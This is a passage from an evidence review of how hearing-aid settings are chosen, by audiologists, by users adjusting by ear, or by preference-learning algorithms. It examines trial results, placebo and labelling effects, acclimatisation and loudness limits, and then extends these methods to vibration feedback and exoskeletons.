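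In a real café, the scene may also change between A and B. Researchers in a laboratory can play the same sentence through both settings, but the woman's friend won't keep repeating a sentence for her. If a coffee grinder starts up during B, she will probably choose A, so a pattern of answers that follows the background noise instead of the gain is a sign of this problem. The hearing aids can measure the sound level during A and B, and the app can discard the answer if the level has changed by more than a few decibels. The app can also let her switch back and forth until she has heard both settings under similar conditions. Or the phone could record a few seconds of the conversation and play the recording through both settings, although she would have to stop listening to her friend while she compared them.

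## Which approach gives users better results?

Even an algorithm that avoids all these problems finds only the sound a user tends to pick on a screen. To learn whether that sound works better for her, researchers have to send people home with hearing aids set in different ways. Most trials of this kind compare an audiologist's fitting with "self-fitting". This can mean that the user adjusts the sound by ear, that an app tests her hearing and applies a formula, or that she picks one of a few ready-made settings.

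### Adjusting by ear, or letting an app do it

The month-long field trial by Sabin and colleagues (2020), backed by Bose, had 75 participants. Those using two wheels came within 1.8 dB of the audiologist's overall gain. According to *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, the match in each band was looser, at 5.6 dB. The overall figure is smaller because differences between bands can cancel out. A user with 5 dB more bass and 5 dB less treble than the audiologist would choose hears about the same loudness but a different tone. Still, 5.6 dB is no more than the typical gap between two adjustments by the same person in Nelson's restaurant experiment, so much of it may come from the imprecision of a single adjustment. The two groups did not differ in measured benefit or in how well they understood speech in noise.

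De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, tested an app that lets users fit their own hearing aids. They randomly assigned 64 adults in South Africa to two groups, both using the same model of hearing aid. In one group, the hearing aid played tones at six frequencies, the user responded in the app, and a formula turned the measured thresholds into gains. In the other, an audiologist measured the thresholds in a soundproof booth, adjusted the hearing aid so that its output in the ear matched NAL-NL2 targets, and explained how to use the device.

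The main outcome was a questionnaire about everyday communication, scored from 1 to 99. After two weeks, scores had improved by 28.1 points with the app and 17.8 with the audiologist. After six weeks, the improvements were 30.1 and 21.4 points, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The plausible range for the six-week difference ran from 0.9 standard deviations in the app's favor to 0.1 in the audiologist's. This is fairly good evidence that the app did no worse. But participants knew who had fitted their hearing aids, and 11 people in the app group had used hearing aids before, compared with six in the audiologist group.

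An app like this automates the audiologist's target rather than learning what the user likes, so the trial shows that a prescription can work without a clinician but provides no evidence about tacit preferences. In a more relevant experiment by Knoetze's group, twenty-eight adults tried over-the-counter hearing aids twice, once adjusting gain and tone themselves and once leaving the settings to an in-app hearing test. The same review reports similar results for both, except that people were more satisfied with the sound and wore the devices longer each day when they had adjusted the settings themselves. However, the researchers replaced some participants partway through, which broke the randomisation. People may also be more satisfied with a sound because they chose it, even if it is no better.

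The largest trial, by Humes and colleagues (2025), assigned 584 people at four American sites to fitting by an audiologist or to one of two self-fitting methods, all with the same hearing aids. Neither self-fitting method gave results worse than the audiologist's by more than the margin set for this non-inferiority trial, at six weeks or at six months, although 119 people had dropped out by six months.

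Two smaller trials had similar results. In a trial of 64 people, Zheng and colleagues found that professionals set more gain at 2,000 Hz than self-fitters did, but neither speech tests nor questionnaires showed a benefit from it. In an industry-backed study, Baltzell and colleagues gave 21 people both kinds of fitting in turn, and self-fitting was again no worse. However, the clinicians in that study departed from best practice in some respects, which may have made self-fitting look better by comparison.

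### Picking from a few settings

*The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes* (Humes, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) included a placebo group, which is rare in this field. All 154 people who completed the trial were new to hearing aids and wore the same high-end model for six weeks. For 53 of them, an audiologist matched the gain to the NAL-NL2 prescription formula and taught them to use the device. Another 50 had the same appointments, but their hearing aids provided no gain. The other 51 watched a video and chose from three ready-made settings, each designed for a common pattern of hearing loss, while listening to speech, music and everyday sounds from a tablet.

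| Result after six weeks | Audiologist | User's own pick | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in everyday communication (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Improvement on a test of speech in noise (points) | 21.3 | 26.6 | 8.7 |
| Satisfaction with the device (score) | 3.80 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Hours worn per day | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Planned to keep the hearing aids | 81% | 55% | 36% |

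Both real treatments clearly beat the placebo on communication and on the speech test. The communication benefit over placebo was 1.25 standard deviations with an audiologist and 0.76 with the user's own pick. The gap between those two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the two approaches work equally well, because a trial of this size would detect a difference that large only about half the time.

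The people who had picked their own setting understood speech much better than the placebo group, but they were hardly more satisfied with the device and not significantly more likely to keep it. A researcher who had asked only about satisfaction might have concluded that their hearing aids did not help.

After the six weeks, Humes and colleagues told everyone which group they had been in and offered a further trial with a full fitting by an audiologist. Nearly everyone who had picked their own setting accepted. Their communication and satisfaction scores rose to about the level of the audiologist group, but their speech scores did not improve significantly. The refitting may have made the sound more comfortable without making speech clearer, or people may have given higher ratings because they knew a professional had now fitted their hearing aids.

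Venkitakrishnan and colleagues compared presets with a prescription more directly. Each of their 37 participants tried, in random order, hearing aids with preset settings, hearing aids fitted to the NAL-NL2 prescription and a personal sound amplifier. The review reports that the presets performed about as well as the prescription on most measures and beat the amplifier on listening effort, sound quality and speech recognition in daily life, but only 54% of participants said they preferred the presets to the amplifier.

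### When the audiologist came out ahead

Wu, Stangl and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes*, reached a different result with 245 new users at two American sites. They compared three kinds of service:

- **Full audiologist care.** The audiologist fitted NAL-NL2, checked it in the ear and adjusted it to the user's comments. Fitting and counselling took 93 minutes on average, and follow-up visits were available.
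- **Limited help.** The audiologist tested the user's hearing, then chose one of four presets and gave brief instructions in a session of at most 30 minutes.
- **No help.** The user listened to the same four presets on a tablet and chose one.

Half the participants in each service had hearing aids costing about $4,400 a pair, and half had a $1,100 pair from the same manufacturer. After about six weeks, participants used a phone questionnaire several times a day for a week to rate how much the hearing aids helped and what difficulties remained. On its five-point scale, scores averaged 4.16 with full care, 3.83 with limited help and 3.85 with no help. Wu and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 0.3 points would matter to patients, because 29 of 39 people in an earlier trial had preferred a device that scored 0.31 points higher than another. People with full care were also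 more satisfied, and they reported wearing the hearing aids all the time in an estimated 89% of their answers, compared with 72% for people with limited help and 77% for those with none. Speech test scores did not differ significantly.

The device can't explain the advantage, because all three services used the same two models. The expensive model scored 0.03 points lower than the cheap one, a difference well within what chance would produce.

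The effects of the fitting are harder to separate from those of the counselling. A short session with an audiologist was evidently not enough, since users who got limited help did no better than those who got none. The audiologists noticed that switching to another preset often failed to stop the whistling that users complained about. The four presets were also expected to suit only 68% of older adults with mild to moderate loss, so about a third of users may have had no good option. This suggests that full care did better because the audiologist could set the gain for each user.

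The researchers support this view with an earlier experiment that used sham fittings. In *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024) gave 30 experienced users two fittings, each followed by three weeks at home. One fitting took up to an hour and included several tests and measurements in the ear, while the other took five minutes. Each time, the audiologist programmed a decoy pair of hearing aids in front of the participant, then secretly swapped it for another pair, whose settings were the same for both fittings. Average outcomes were the same after both fittings, so an impressive appointment didn't improve results by itself.

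But nobody in that experiment received counselling about their hearing aids. The experiment rules out the mere experience of a long fitting as the explanation, but leaves open whether new users benefit from learning when to use each feature and what to expect. To find out, researchers would need four groups, covering every combination of individual or preset gain and full or minimal counselling. Until then, the 0.3 points can be attributed only to the fitting and counselling together.

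In the trial's one useful comparison between a formula and a choice, users did about as well when the audiologist used their audiogram to choose one of the four presets as when they chose one themselves by ear. The difference was 0.02 points, with a plausible range of about 0.2 either way, so who chooses seems to matter little when there are only four options.

Wu and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have missed the advantage of full care because they asked people to look back over several weeks, while the phone questionnaire asked about the last few hours. Their own data don't fully support this, because full care was still ahead by 0.36 and 0.27 points when participants filled in the same questionnaire from memory. The limited presets and the choice of questions may be better explanations.

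Albazee, Alismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, reviewed seven randomised trials with 1,092 participants. The average difference in reported benefit was 0.01 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from 0.44 in favour of the audiologist to 0.46 in favour of self-fitting, and the trials disagreed with one another far more than chance would explain. The satisfaction result was sensitive to one trial, by De Sousa, without which it favoured professional fitting by 0.65. Albazee and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and warn against reading it as proof that the two approaches are equivalent. Even a precise average would be hard for a designer to use, because it combines presets, hearing tests and adjustment by ear, and the designer has to build one of them.

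### The comparisons that are missing

None of these trials tests an algorithm that infers what a user likes. The evidence for such algorithms comes from smaller studies that compared them with weaker alternatives. Jensen and colleagues compared settings from SoundSense Learn with an automatic setting that had not been fine-tuned, and Keidser and Alamudi compared trained hearing aids with their starting prescription. An algorithm could beat both alternatives and still do no better than a good audiologist or a user adjusting two wheels for ten minutes.

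The field lacks a blinded trial comparing algorithmic inference with both a carefully fine-tuned prescription and plain self-adjustment. Such a trial wouldn't need new technology, because one pair of hearing aids could store all three settings under neutral names. The woman from the café could use each setting for a couple of weeks, in random order. She would hear that they differed but wouldn't know which method produced each one. During those weeks she would answer prompts on her phone about how well she was following the conversation, and at the end she would repeat sentences in noise with each setting.

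A fourth setting would make the trial more convincing. To create it, an app would present the usual comparisons, ignore her answers and save a setting that suited another user with a similar audiogram. If she liked it as much as the setting built from her answers, the algorithm's success would be due more to her feeling consulted than to anything it had learned.

Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose 65% of users prefer the algorithm's setting to their own adjustment. With 20 participants, as in the main SoundSense Learn trial, at least 15 would have to choose the algorithm's setting for the result to be statistically significant, and that would happen only a quarter of the time. A trial would need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

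### A preference between identical hearing aids

Counting how many people prefer a setting is the weakest way to judge these methods, though it is the obvious one, because people readily form preferences between identical hearing aids.

When digital hearing aids were new, Bentler and colleagues (2003) told users they were wearing either a "digital" or a "conventional" device. All the devices were digital, and for some participants the two were identical. Participants reported results in daily life that were about 0.4 standard deviations better with the device labeled "digital". That difference is a third of the benefit of real amplification over a placebo in the audiologist group of Humes and colleagues' trial.

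*How One Word Can Change Everything* (Taylor, 2026) describes two later experiments in which Dawes and colleagues compared two acoustically identical hearing aids, calling one "new" and the other "conventional". In 2011, 15 of 20 experienced users preferred the "new" one, and the other five had no preference. In 2013, 16 users rated the sound quality of the "new" hearing aid 8.1 out of 10 and the other 7.4. They also scored higher on a speech test with the "new" one, 71% compared with 67%, perhaps because they tried harder. Experiments therefore need to hide which device is which even when they use a speech test.

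These labels pushed nearly everyone in the same direction, but sham fittings have a less predictable effect. Naylor and colleagues fitted 40 people twice with the same prescription, once involving them in the decisions and once treating them as passive patients. Thirty-four preferred one of the two fittings. In the experiment where the audiologist swapped the hearing aids, Wu and colleagues told the 30 participants to judge only how the hearing aids performed, and allowed them to answer "no preference." Twenty-two had a preference, 14 for the long fitting and eight for the short one. These 22 rated their certainty at about 7 out of 10 and gave sensible reasons, such as "The first fitting sounded clearer."

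Some of these people may have been responding to the fitting. Others may have had an easier three weeks, with fewer noisy dinners, and credited the hearing aids, so a confident preference with a plausible reason doesn't show that two settings differ. The split between settings is more informative. If the 22 had chosen at random, they would have split at least as unevenly as 14 to eight 29% of the time, so these answers give no reason to think that one fitting was better. In contrast, the result of 29 out of 39 behind the 0.3-point threshold would be very unlikely by chance.

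Not every cue changes people's ratings. Humes and colleagues charged some participants $3,600 for their hearing aids and others $600, and found that price had no effect on satisfaction or reported benefit. But researchers can't know in advance which cues will matter. *Prioritizing research on over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids for age-related hearing loss* notes that trials of products on sale usually leave the branding visible. Four of the eight trials it lists had industry sponsors.

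### A prediction that users had already heard

*Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference* (Lelic, Marmel and Balling, September 2026) reports an impressive result for a tool meant to help people choose a hearing aid before wearing one. The user compares two sound profiles in five recorded scenes: a car, a park, a kitchen, a noisy restaurant and solo piano music. One profile emphasises speech or another main sound, and the other keeps more of the background to sound natural. After each scene the user picks a favourite or says "no preference", and the tool then recommends one of two hearing aids.

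Seventeen people in Danish clinics, 12 of them new to hearing aids, took home the hearing aid the tool recommended and the one it rejected, and alternated between them daily for two weeks. When asked which they wanted to buy, 15 of the 17 (88%) chose the recommended one. Random guessing would produce a result at least this far from an even split, in either direction, only about twice in a thousand trials. The popularity of one hearing aid doesn't explain the result, because always guessing the more popular one would have been right for only ten people.

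So the match was not luck, but it could still have come from suggestion, because the clinicians had told participants which hearing aid fitted their result before the two weeks began. In Dawes's 2011 experiment, where the hearing aids sounded identical, 15 of 20 people followed the label and five were undecided. If those five had been forced to choose and had split evenly, 17 or 18 of the 20 would have chosen the labelled device, which is also about 88%. The comparison is not exact, because the hearing aids in this study did sound different and people had two weeks to notice. But a label alone can evidently produce agreement this high, so we can't tell from this result how much the tool contributed.

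Lelic and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have affected the results, but reply that clinicians are meant to share the result in practice. That is a fair defence of the tool as a way to help someone settle on a hearing aid, but it doesn't support the word "predicts" in the title. Participants wore the two devices for similar lengths of time, 7.5 and 6.7 hours a day, so they probably didn't ignore either one. They could still have favoured the one they expected to like.

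The study also excluded everyone for whom the tool found no preference, and it did not report how many there were. In an earlier evaluation of the tool, only about 40% of patients had a moderate or strong preference. If the tool were right for 88% of those patients and no better than chance for the rest, it would be right for about 65% of all patients, compared with 50% by chance. The true figure could be higher, because the study also included people with weak preferences, but the 88% can't apply to all clinic patients.

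The authors work for the manufacturer WSA or its research laboratory, ORCA Labs, and a WSA hearing centre helped recruit participants and collect data. These ties don't make the result wrong, but the company chose a design that favoured its own tool at two points.

A better version would take little extra work. The clinic could include everyone, cover the brand names and keep the tool's recommendation in a sealed envelope until the user had chosen. To measure the effect of suggestion as well, researchers could tell a random half of participants the opposite of what the tool had recommended, and explain the deception afterwards. Those people would be responding to the sound if they still chose the hearing aid the tool had actually recommended, and to what they had been told if they chose the other one.

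### The three approaches side by side

Audiologists' fittings have the strongest evidence of benefit, though it is less clear that they beat a good self-fitting method. In the few trials that isolate adjustment by ear, it has done about as well as audiologists' fittings. Some people like the results of algorithms that infer preferences, but the evidence does not show that they would do worse without the algorithm.

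| Approach | Information used | Burden on the user | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's target and fine-tuning | Audiogram, sound level in the ear, the user's comments | Appointments, and a wait before each correction | Differences between people with the same audiogram, and wishes they can't put into words | Strong for benefit over a placebo; mixed for an advantage over self-fitting |
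| Self-adjustment | Settings the user chooses while listening | About a minute per adjustment, with several needed for a reliable average | Settings the controls can't reach, and preferences far from the starting point | Moderate: a month-long field trial and a flawed crossover trial, both with similar results to the alternative |
| Algorithmic inference | Comparisons, ratings or past adjustments, sometimes with the surroundings | Ten to 24 comparisons per situation, or weeks of corrections | The reason for a choice, and users who have stopped responding | Weak: small studies, often by manufacturers, with no blinded trial against both alternatives |

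## What if the sound a user prefers is not the one that helps most?

A blinded trial of all three approaches would show which setting the woman from the café likes best and which one helps her understand the most speech, and these could be different. New users often choose less gain than prescribed, especially at high frequencies, where many consonants lie. The softer sound is more comfortable, but it may keep her from hearing whether her friend said "cat" or "cats".

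*Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise* (2020) describes a double-blind trial in which 24 new users wore the same hearing aids with two settings, for four weeks each, in random order. One setting was the manufacturer's default. For the other, an investigator matched the gain in the ear to the NAL-NL2 prescription. Defaults typically give less high-frequency gain than this prescription.

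With the prescribed gain, participants typically recognised 15% more words when speech was soft (50 dB) and 4% more at an ordinary level (65 dB). Their scores for sentences in noise did not differ significantly. A user who chooses less gain may therefore lose little in a noisy café but a good deal when someone speaks quietly at home. This fits what happened in Nelson's simulated restaurant, where people understood speech at 65 dB about as well with gains they had chosen themselves as with prescribed ones.

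After trying both, 79% of the participants preferred the prescribed setting. But in another trial, which Knoetze and colleagues summarise, new users rated a setting with less gain as more comfortable, and their preferences didn't change over six weeks. Experience with more gain apparently leads some people to prefer it, but not others.

### Does a new user come to want more gain?

Many audiologists expect new users to want more gain as they get used to amplified sound. This is one kind of acclimatisation. In another kind, a user may understand more after a few months with the same gain, and the two don't have to happen together.

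Convery, Keidser and Dillon (2005), in *A review and analysis*, searched 14 papers for evidence of the change in preference and re-examined data on 175 people from three of them. The 98 new users did not prefer significantly less gain than the 77 experienced users, and the new users' preferences did not change over the first year. Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues (2006), in *Do new hearing aid users prefer less low-frequency, high-frequency, or overall gain*, put the difference between new and experienced users at no more than 2 dB. They added that nobody had yet tested the question directly while controlling for all the relevant factors.

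The same group then ran their own trial, reported in *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing-aid users* (Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues, 2008). They gave 50 new and 26 experienced users three programmes: the NAL-NL1 prescription, a version with less low-frequency gain and a version with less high-frequency gain. They measured the new users' preferences in daily life after one, four and 13 months.

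The worse a new user's hearing was, the further their preferred gain fell below that of experienced users. New users with greater losses came to want more gain, but they had not caught up after 13 months. This may explain why the earlier data showed so little change. Someone with a mild loss needs only a few decibels of gain and has little to get used to, so an average over mild and severe losses can hide the change. The over-the-counter users' gain barely changed in a year, which also fits this explanation, since most of them had mild to moderate losses.

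Half of the participants preferred the version with less high-frequency gain, and their hearing tests didn't predict who would. An audiologist therefore can't tell from a patient's file whether their dislike of high frequencies will pass. NAL-NL2 recommends gradual adaptation for new users with moderate or severe loss, although The Hearing Review's *What's New About NAL-NL2* (2012) notes that several studies conflict with the finding behind this advice.

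The evidence that users learn to understand more speech is also mixed. In *Auditory acclimatization in new adult hearing aid users*, Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with a comparison group, which matters because people get better at a speech test just by repeating it. Of the 18 studies that tested speech recognition, ten found acclimatisation, seven found none and one had mixed results.

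The largest effect was in new users with severe hearing loss who wore their hearing aids consistently. In 30 days, the SNR at which they could follow speech improved by 4.1 dB. Experienced users improved by 0.8 dB, presumably through practice, so acclimatisation would account for the other 3.3 dB. New users who had milder losses or wore their hearing aids irregularly did not improve. In another study, word scores in the aided ear rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

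Most of the improvement came in the first 4 to 12 weeks. Wentzel and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality and concluded that acclimatisation is unlikely to be the main reason a fitting succeeds.

### Follow the preference or raise the gain?

An audiologist could give the woman the sound she prefers today. The best argument for this is that hearing aids don't help people who don't wear them. *Hearing Aids For Adults*, a guidance page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, cites a study in which 37.6% of owners used their hearing aids infrequently. That figure doesn't show how many of them disliked the sound, but a user who finds her hearing aids harsh has an obvious reason to take them out.

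Suppose a hearing aid user recognises 30 more words in every hundred of soft speech with the prescribed gain than without hearing aids, but only 15 more with the gain she prefers. If she wears the prescribed setting for four hours a day and the preferred one for ten, a crude measure of daily benefit is 30 × 4 = 120 for the prescribed setting and 15 × 10 = 150 for the preferred one. The prescribed setting gives more benefit only if she wears it for more than five hours a day.

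Alternatively, the audiologist could start near her preference and raise the gain over several weeks. The argument is that she can't judge a benefit she hasn't experienced. On her first day, she can hear that the prescribed sound is sharp, but she doesn't yet know how it would feel to follow a quiet conversation without effort. Hayes, Pumford and Cornelisse (2012), in *Evaluation of an Automatic Adaptation Manager*, add that people get used only to the sound they receive, so a user who stays at low gain can't adapt to more.

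Trial and error doesn't necessarily lead users to the recommended setting either. *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low Income Communities* followed 36 people who chose among ready-made settings with support from community health workers. Over six months, 29 of them changed their choice at least once, but the share whose choice matched the clinical recommendation fell from 42% to 28%. The recommendation may not have been best for everyone, however.

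The woman's inexperience is a good reason to let her live with more gain for a few weeks and then ask her again, but not to ignore her answer after that. If her loss is mild, there is so little evidence that her preference will change that the audiologist may as well follow it from the start, provided she can still hear soft speech. If her loss is more severe, the extra amplification would help her more and she is more likely to come to like it, so a gradual increase is worth trying.

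### Raising the gain a little each week

Most manufacturers' fitting software has a tool for starting new users below the prescribed target. The version in *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time* has three levels. The first gives less gain and a flatter balance between low and high frequencies, the second is intermediate, and the third is the full prescription.

Some hearing aids make the change automatically. Hayes and colleagues, who all worked for the manufacturer Unitron, tested such a feature with 16 new and 20 experienced users. The software set the starting gain based on each person's age, hearing loss and experience, then raised it by 5% of the target per week, assuming ten hours of use a day. If a user starts at 15 dB and her target is 20 dB, the gain rises by 1 dB a week for five weeks, and she is very unlikely to notice any single step.

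New users' ratings of how loud speech sounded in a test booth did not change significantly over the five weeks, but their average diary rating rose slightly, from just below "comfortable" to just above it. On average, participants changed the volume by less than about 1 dB, so they were not turning the sound back down. New users also tended to rate speech in the booth as clearer over time, but the higher gain could have caused this without any acclimatisation. The study had no group whose gain stayed the same, so it is hard to separate the effect of gain from that of acclimatisation.

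Convery and Keidser (2011) did include such a group in *Transitioning Hearing Aid Users with Severe and Profound Loss*. Their 23 participants were long-term users whose own hearing aids differed significantly from the NAL-RP prescription. Over 15 weeks, the researchers gradually moved one group's settings to the prescription and left the other group's unchanged. Neither the participants nor the testers knew who was in which group.

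The people whose sound was changing rated loudness, sound quality and intelligibility about the same throughout. At the end, participants overall still preferred their original sound, but those who had moved to the prescription liked it more than they had at first, even though their speech recognition had got worse. So people can grow to like a setting that makes speech harder to understand, without noticing that they understand less. The trial was small, and its participants had severe or profound hearing loss, which may have left them little able to use the extra high-frequency gain. Still, it shows that coming to prefer a setting doesn't prove that it helps, and Convery and Keidser recommend testing speech recognition throughout such a transition.

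Steps too small to notice are comfortable, but the woman can't object to a change she hasn't heard. She should therefore agree to the whole plan beforehand, including how far the gain will rise, over how many weeks, and what the audiologist hopes she will get from it. Her app should show how far the gain has risen and let her pause the increase or return to an earlier setting.

The designer also has to decide what happens if she turns the volume down. In their study, Hayes and colleagues switched off the features that learn from the volume control. If those features ran alongside the schedule, the schedule might add 1 dB a week while the device learned to take 1 dB away, and neither she nor her audiologist would know why the gain had stopped rising. A simpler rule is to pause the schedule after repeated reductions and ask her about them.

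At the end, the audiologist can let her compare the first and latest settings without telling her which is which, and test how well she understands soft speech with each. If she neither prefers the higher gain nor understands more with it, there is no reason to keep it. Over-the-counter users have no audiologist to run these tests. Knoetze and colleagues suggest studying whether users' ratings of comfort and audibility could guide the increase instead.

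### Sounds the user never hears

A user can hear when there is too much treble, but she can't tell that a sound is missing when the hearing aid has removed it. In the café, a strongly directional microphone makes her friend's voice stand out, but it also turns down the voice of a waiter behind her. *An Intelligent Directionality System for Hearing Aids Incorporating Deep Neural Networks* lists a footstep, a doorbell and a voice from behind among the sounds that too much directionality can make harder to detect. Strong noise reduction can also turn down a faint voice along with the noise.

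Paired comparisons are badly suited to finding this out. Suppose the woman compares an ordinary microphone with a directional one 24 times and listens to each for ten seconds. She spends four minutes with the directional one. If someone speaks to her from behind once an hour on average, the chance that it happens during those four minutes is

1 − e^(−4/60) ≈ 6%

Even then, she would hear her friend clearly and vote for the directional microphone. If the same voice interrupted while she was using the ordinary microphone, she might count it as noise and vote against that setting. More comparisons would reduce the algorithm's uncertainty about her preference but provide no information about what she had missed. A trainable hearing aid has the same problem, since nobody adjusts the volume because of a sound they didn't hear.

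The directional system above has a mode that preserves awareness of the surroundings when nobody is speaking. That should help her hear the doorbell while she reads, but not the waiter while her friend is talking. To help with the waiter, a designer needs to know how audible a voice from the side or back has to be before a listener notices it and turns. *The minimum monitoring signal-to-noise ratio for off-axis signals* proposes measuring this. A designer could then use the strongest directionality that keeps such voices above the minimum.

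An audiologist can also play a voice from behind the woman at unpredictable moments and count how often she turns round with each setting. The friend across the table can report when the woman didn't answer the waiter. Once the woman knows what she misses with the directional microphone, she may still choose it for the café, but she will have information that she couldn't get from the comparisons.

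### A liking, a preference and a goal

"What she wants" can mean what she likes at the moment, what she prefers after experience, or what she hopes to be able to do. Suppose she wants to follow her family's conversation at dinner. In the quiet dining room, an "s" reaches her at 46 dB from her son, who speaks loudly, and at 40 dB from her granddaughter, who speaks softly. Her threshold at 4,000 Hz is 60 dB, so she hears the "s" only if the hearing aid amplifies it above that level.

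| What decides the setting | Gain at 4,000 Hz | Son's "s" after amplification | Granddaughter's "s" after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she likes on the first day | 12 dB | 58 dB, inaudible | 52 dB, inaudible |
| What she prefers after three months | 16 dB | 62 dB, audible | 56 dB, inaudible |
| Following the whole family | 22 dB | 68 dB, audible | 62 dB, audible |

The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. After three months, her preference is based on plenty of experience with louder talkers and the television, which fill most of her week. But the sound she prefers still doesn't help her enough at Sunday dinner, where she may think that the girl mumbles.

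The COSI questionnaire makes this goal part of the fitting, which is more useful than asking only whether she is satisfied. *Auditory Acclimatization in New Hearing Aid Users*, a summary for clinicians by Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues, notes that scores on communication questionnaires often improved over time when satisfaction scores did not. An audiologist interviewed in *Using Data to Personalize Hearing Aid Fittings and Patient Care* (Hamilton, 2026) says that even a technically excellent fitting has to improve "the parts of life that matter" to the patient.

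The goal doesn't specify a gain, so the audiologist has to find one by testing soft speech. She can then explain that with 22 dB the woman should catch more of what her granddaughter says, but the cutlery will sound sharper. The woman may want a separate programme for Sundays, or decide that the extra words aren't worth the clatter. The second choice would be reasonable, because comfort can be a goal too. Someone who wants to get through a long restaurant dinner without becoming exhausted may accept less gain and a few missed words.

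### A limit on loudness

No preference should override the limit on the hearing aid's maximum output. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, three people with very powerful hearing aids turned the volume up over time. An algorithm that followed such choices without a limit could keep raising the output, and every 3 dB increase doubles the sound energy that reaches the ear.

An audiologist finds a user's discomfort level by playing tones at several frequencies and raising them 5 dB at a time until the user calls them uncomfortably loud. The hearing aid's output should stay below that level. If the output limit is 100 dB and the gain is 22 dB, soft speech at 50 dB comes out at 72 dB, while a slammed door at 90 dB comes out at 100 dB instead of 112. The user can therefore have more gain for quiet voices without more exposure to very loud sound.

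A person may tolerate, or even enjoy, sound levels that damage hearing over time, so a limit based on discomfort is not enough to keep them safe. The device also needs a limit based on the risk of damage, and should apply whichever of the two is lower. The learning algorithm can choose any setting below that limit but should not be able to raise it, however often the user turns up the volume.

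## Which of these methods work for other assistive AI?

Hearing aids are unusually well suited to learning preferences by trial and error, as long as they stay below their output limit. They have only a few settings that a user can tell apart, and she hears the result of a change at once and can undo it with a tap. She can also perceive both options in a comparison, except for sounds the hearing aid removes, so her choice is usually evidence about both. Many other assistive systems meet fewer of these conditions.

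| System | Few settings? | Immediate result? | Reversible? | Does the user perceive both options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid gain | Yes | Mostly, though some preferences change over months | Yes | Yes |
| Vibration in a game controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps the wearer move) | Yes, in simple designs | After several steps | Yes, unless the wearer falls | One at a time, while moving |
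| Cochlear implant | No | Can take months | Yes, but the user may have to relearn | Yes |
| Retinal implant | No | Yes | Mostly, but a bad setting can hurt | Yes, but without seeing the original |
| Sound-alert app for deaf users | Varies | Sometimes | Not if the user misses a warning | No, a missed sound leaves no trace |
| AI agent that shops or sends messages | No | Often days later | Often not | Usually only the action it took |

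### Forty questions about a vibration

A game controller meets all four conditions, so it is a good test of whether the comparison method works outside hearing. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people aged 18 to 43 compared vibrations on an Xbox controller. The vibrations differed in strength, rhythm, the balance between the controller's two motors, and the share of each pulse cycle the motors were on. In each of 40 rounds, participants felt two three-second vibrations as often as they liked, chose one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

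A Gaussian process estimated the value of every vibration from these answers, much as in the hearing aid systems, but it also used the confidence ratings. The system assigned a noise level to each rating, from 9.0 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". Apart from a small constant for other errors, the model's formula is

chance of choosing the better vibration = Φ(difference in value / noise)

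If two vibrations differ in value by 1, the chance of choosing the higher-valued one is 54% at a confidence of 1, 72% at 3, 93% at 4 and almost 100% at 5. An unsure answer therefore hardly changes the estimates, while a confident one can change them a lot. This is risky because people can be confident without good reason, as in the hearing aid experiment with sham fittings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed scale may not suit everyone.

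The 40 rounds took just under 13 minutes on average. Each participant then compared four more pairs, and the model correctly predicted 48 of the 52 choices (92.3%). Most of these were easy to predict. One pair contained the vibrations the model rated highest and lowest. Another contained the highest-rated vibration and a middling one, and this pair was repeated with the positions swapped. The remaining pair contained two very different vibrations with a large predicted gap in preference. The result shows that the model could distinguish good vibrations from bad ones, but not that it had found the best one.

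Participants also designed their own ideal vibrations with manual controls. On average, the model ranked a participant's best design above 81% of all possible vibrations. Zhang and colleagues see this as strong agreement, but the top 19% is a large region when there are four settings. It is about as large as a block covering two-thirds of each setting's range, since 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.19. The manual designs may also have been imprecise, so the model isn't necessarily wrong where it disagrees with them. Participants rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibration at 6.5 out of 7, but they weren't given a blind choice between it and their own design. Hearing aid research lacks the same comparison.

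The system chose questions to learn about the whole range of vibrations, even parts unlikely to contain the user's favourite. This makes the search for a single best setting slower. But if the phone later enters a silent mode that limits vibration strength, the model can pick a good vibration from those still allowed without asking the user more questions.

### Comparing while walking

The wearer of an exoskeleton has to walk with a setting to judge it. By the time she tries the second setting, her legs are more tired and her stride may have changed. According to *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, a 2026 survey, the main obstacle to learning complex controls from comparisons is that it is difficult to apply two kinds of assistance in the same state. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), researchers limited each person to 12 comparisons, timed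 so that wearers would not tire or forget the first setting.

*User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used self-adjustment instead. Eleven healthy adults walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton and used a remote control to change four timings, such as when the motors pushed hardest. They typically tried about 30 settings and took 10.9 minutes on average to find one they liked. The timings they chose varied widely between people, in some cases by up to 22.5% of a stride.

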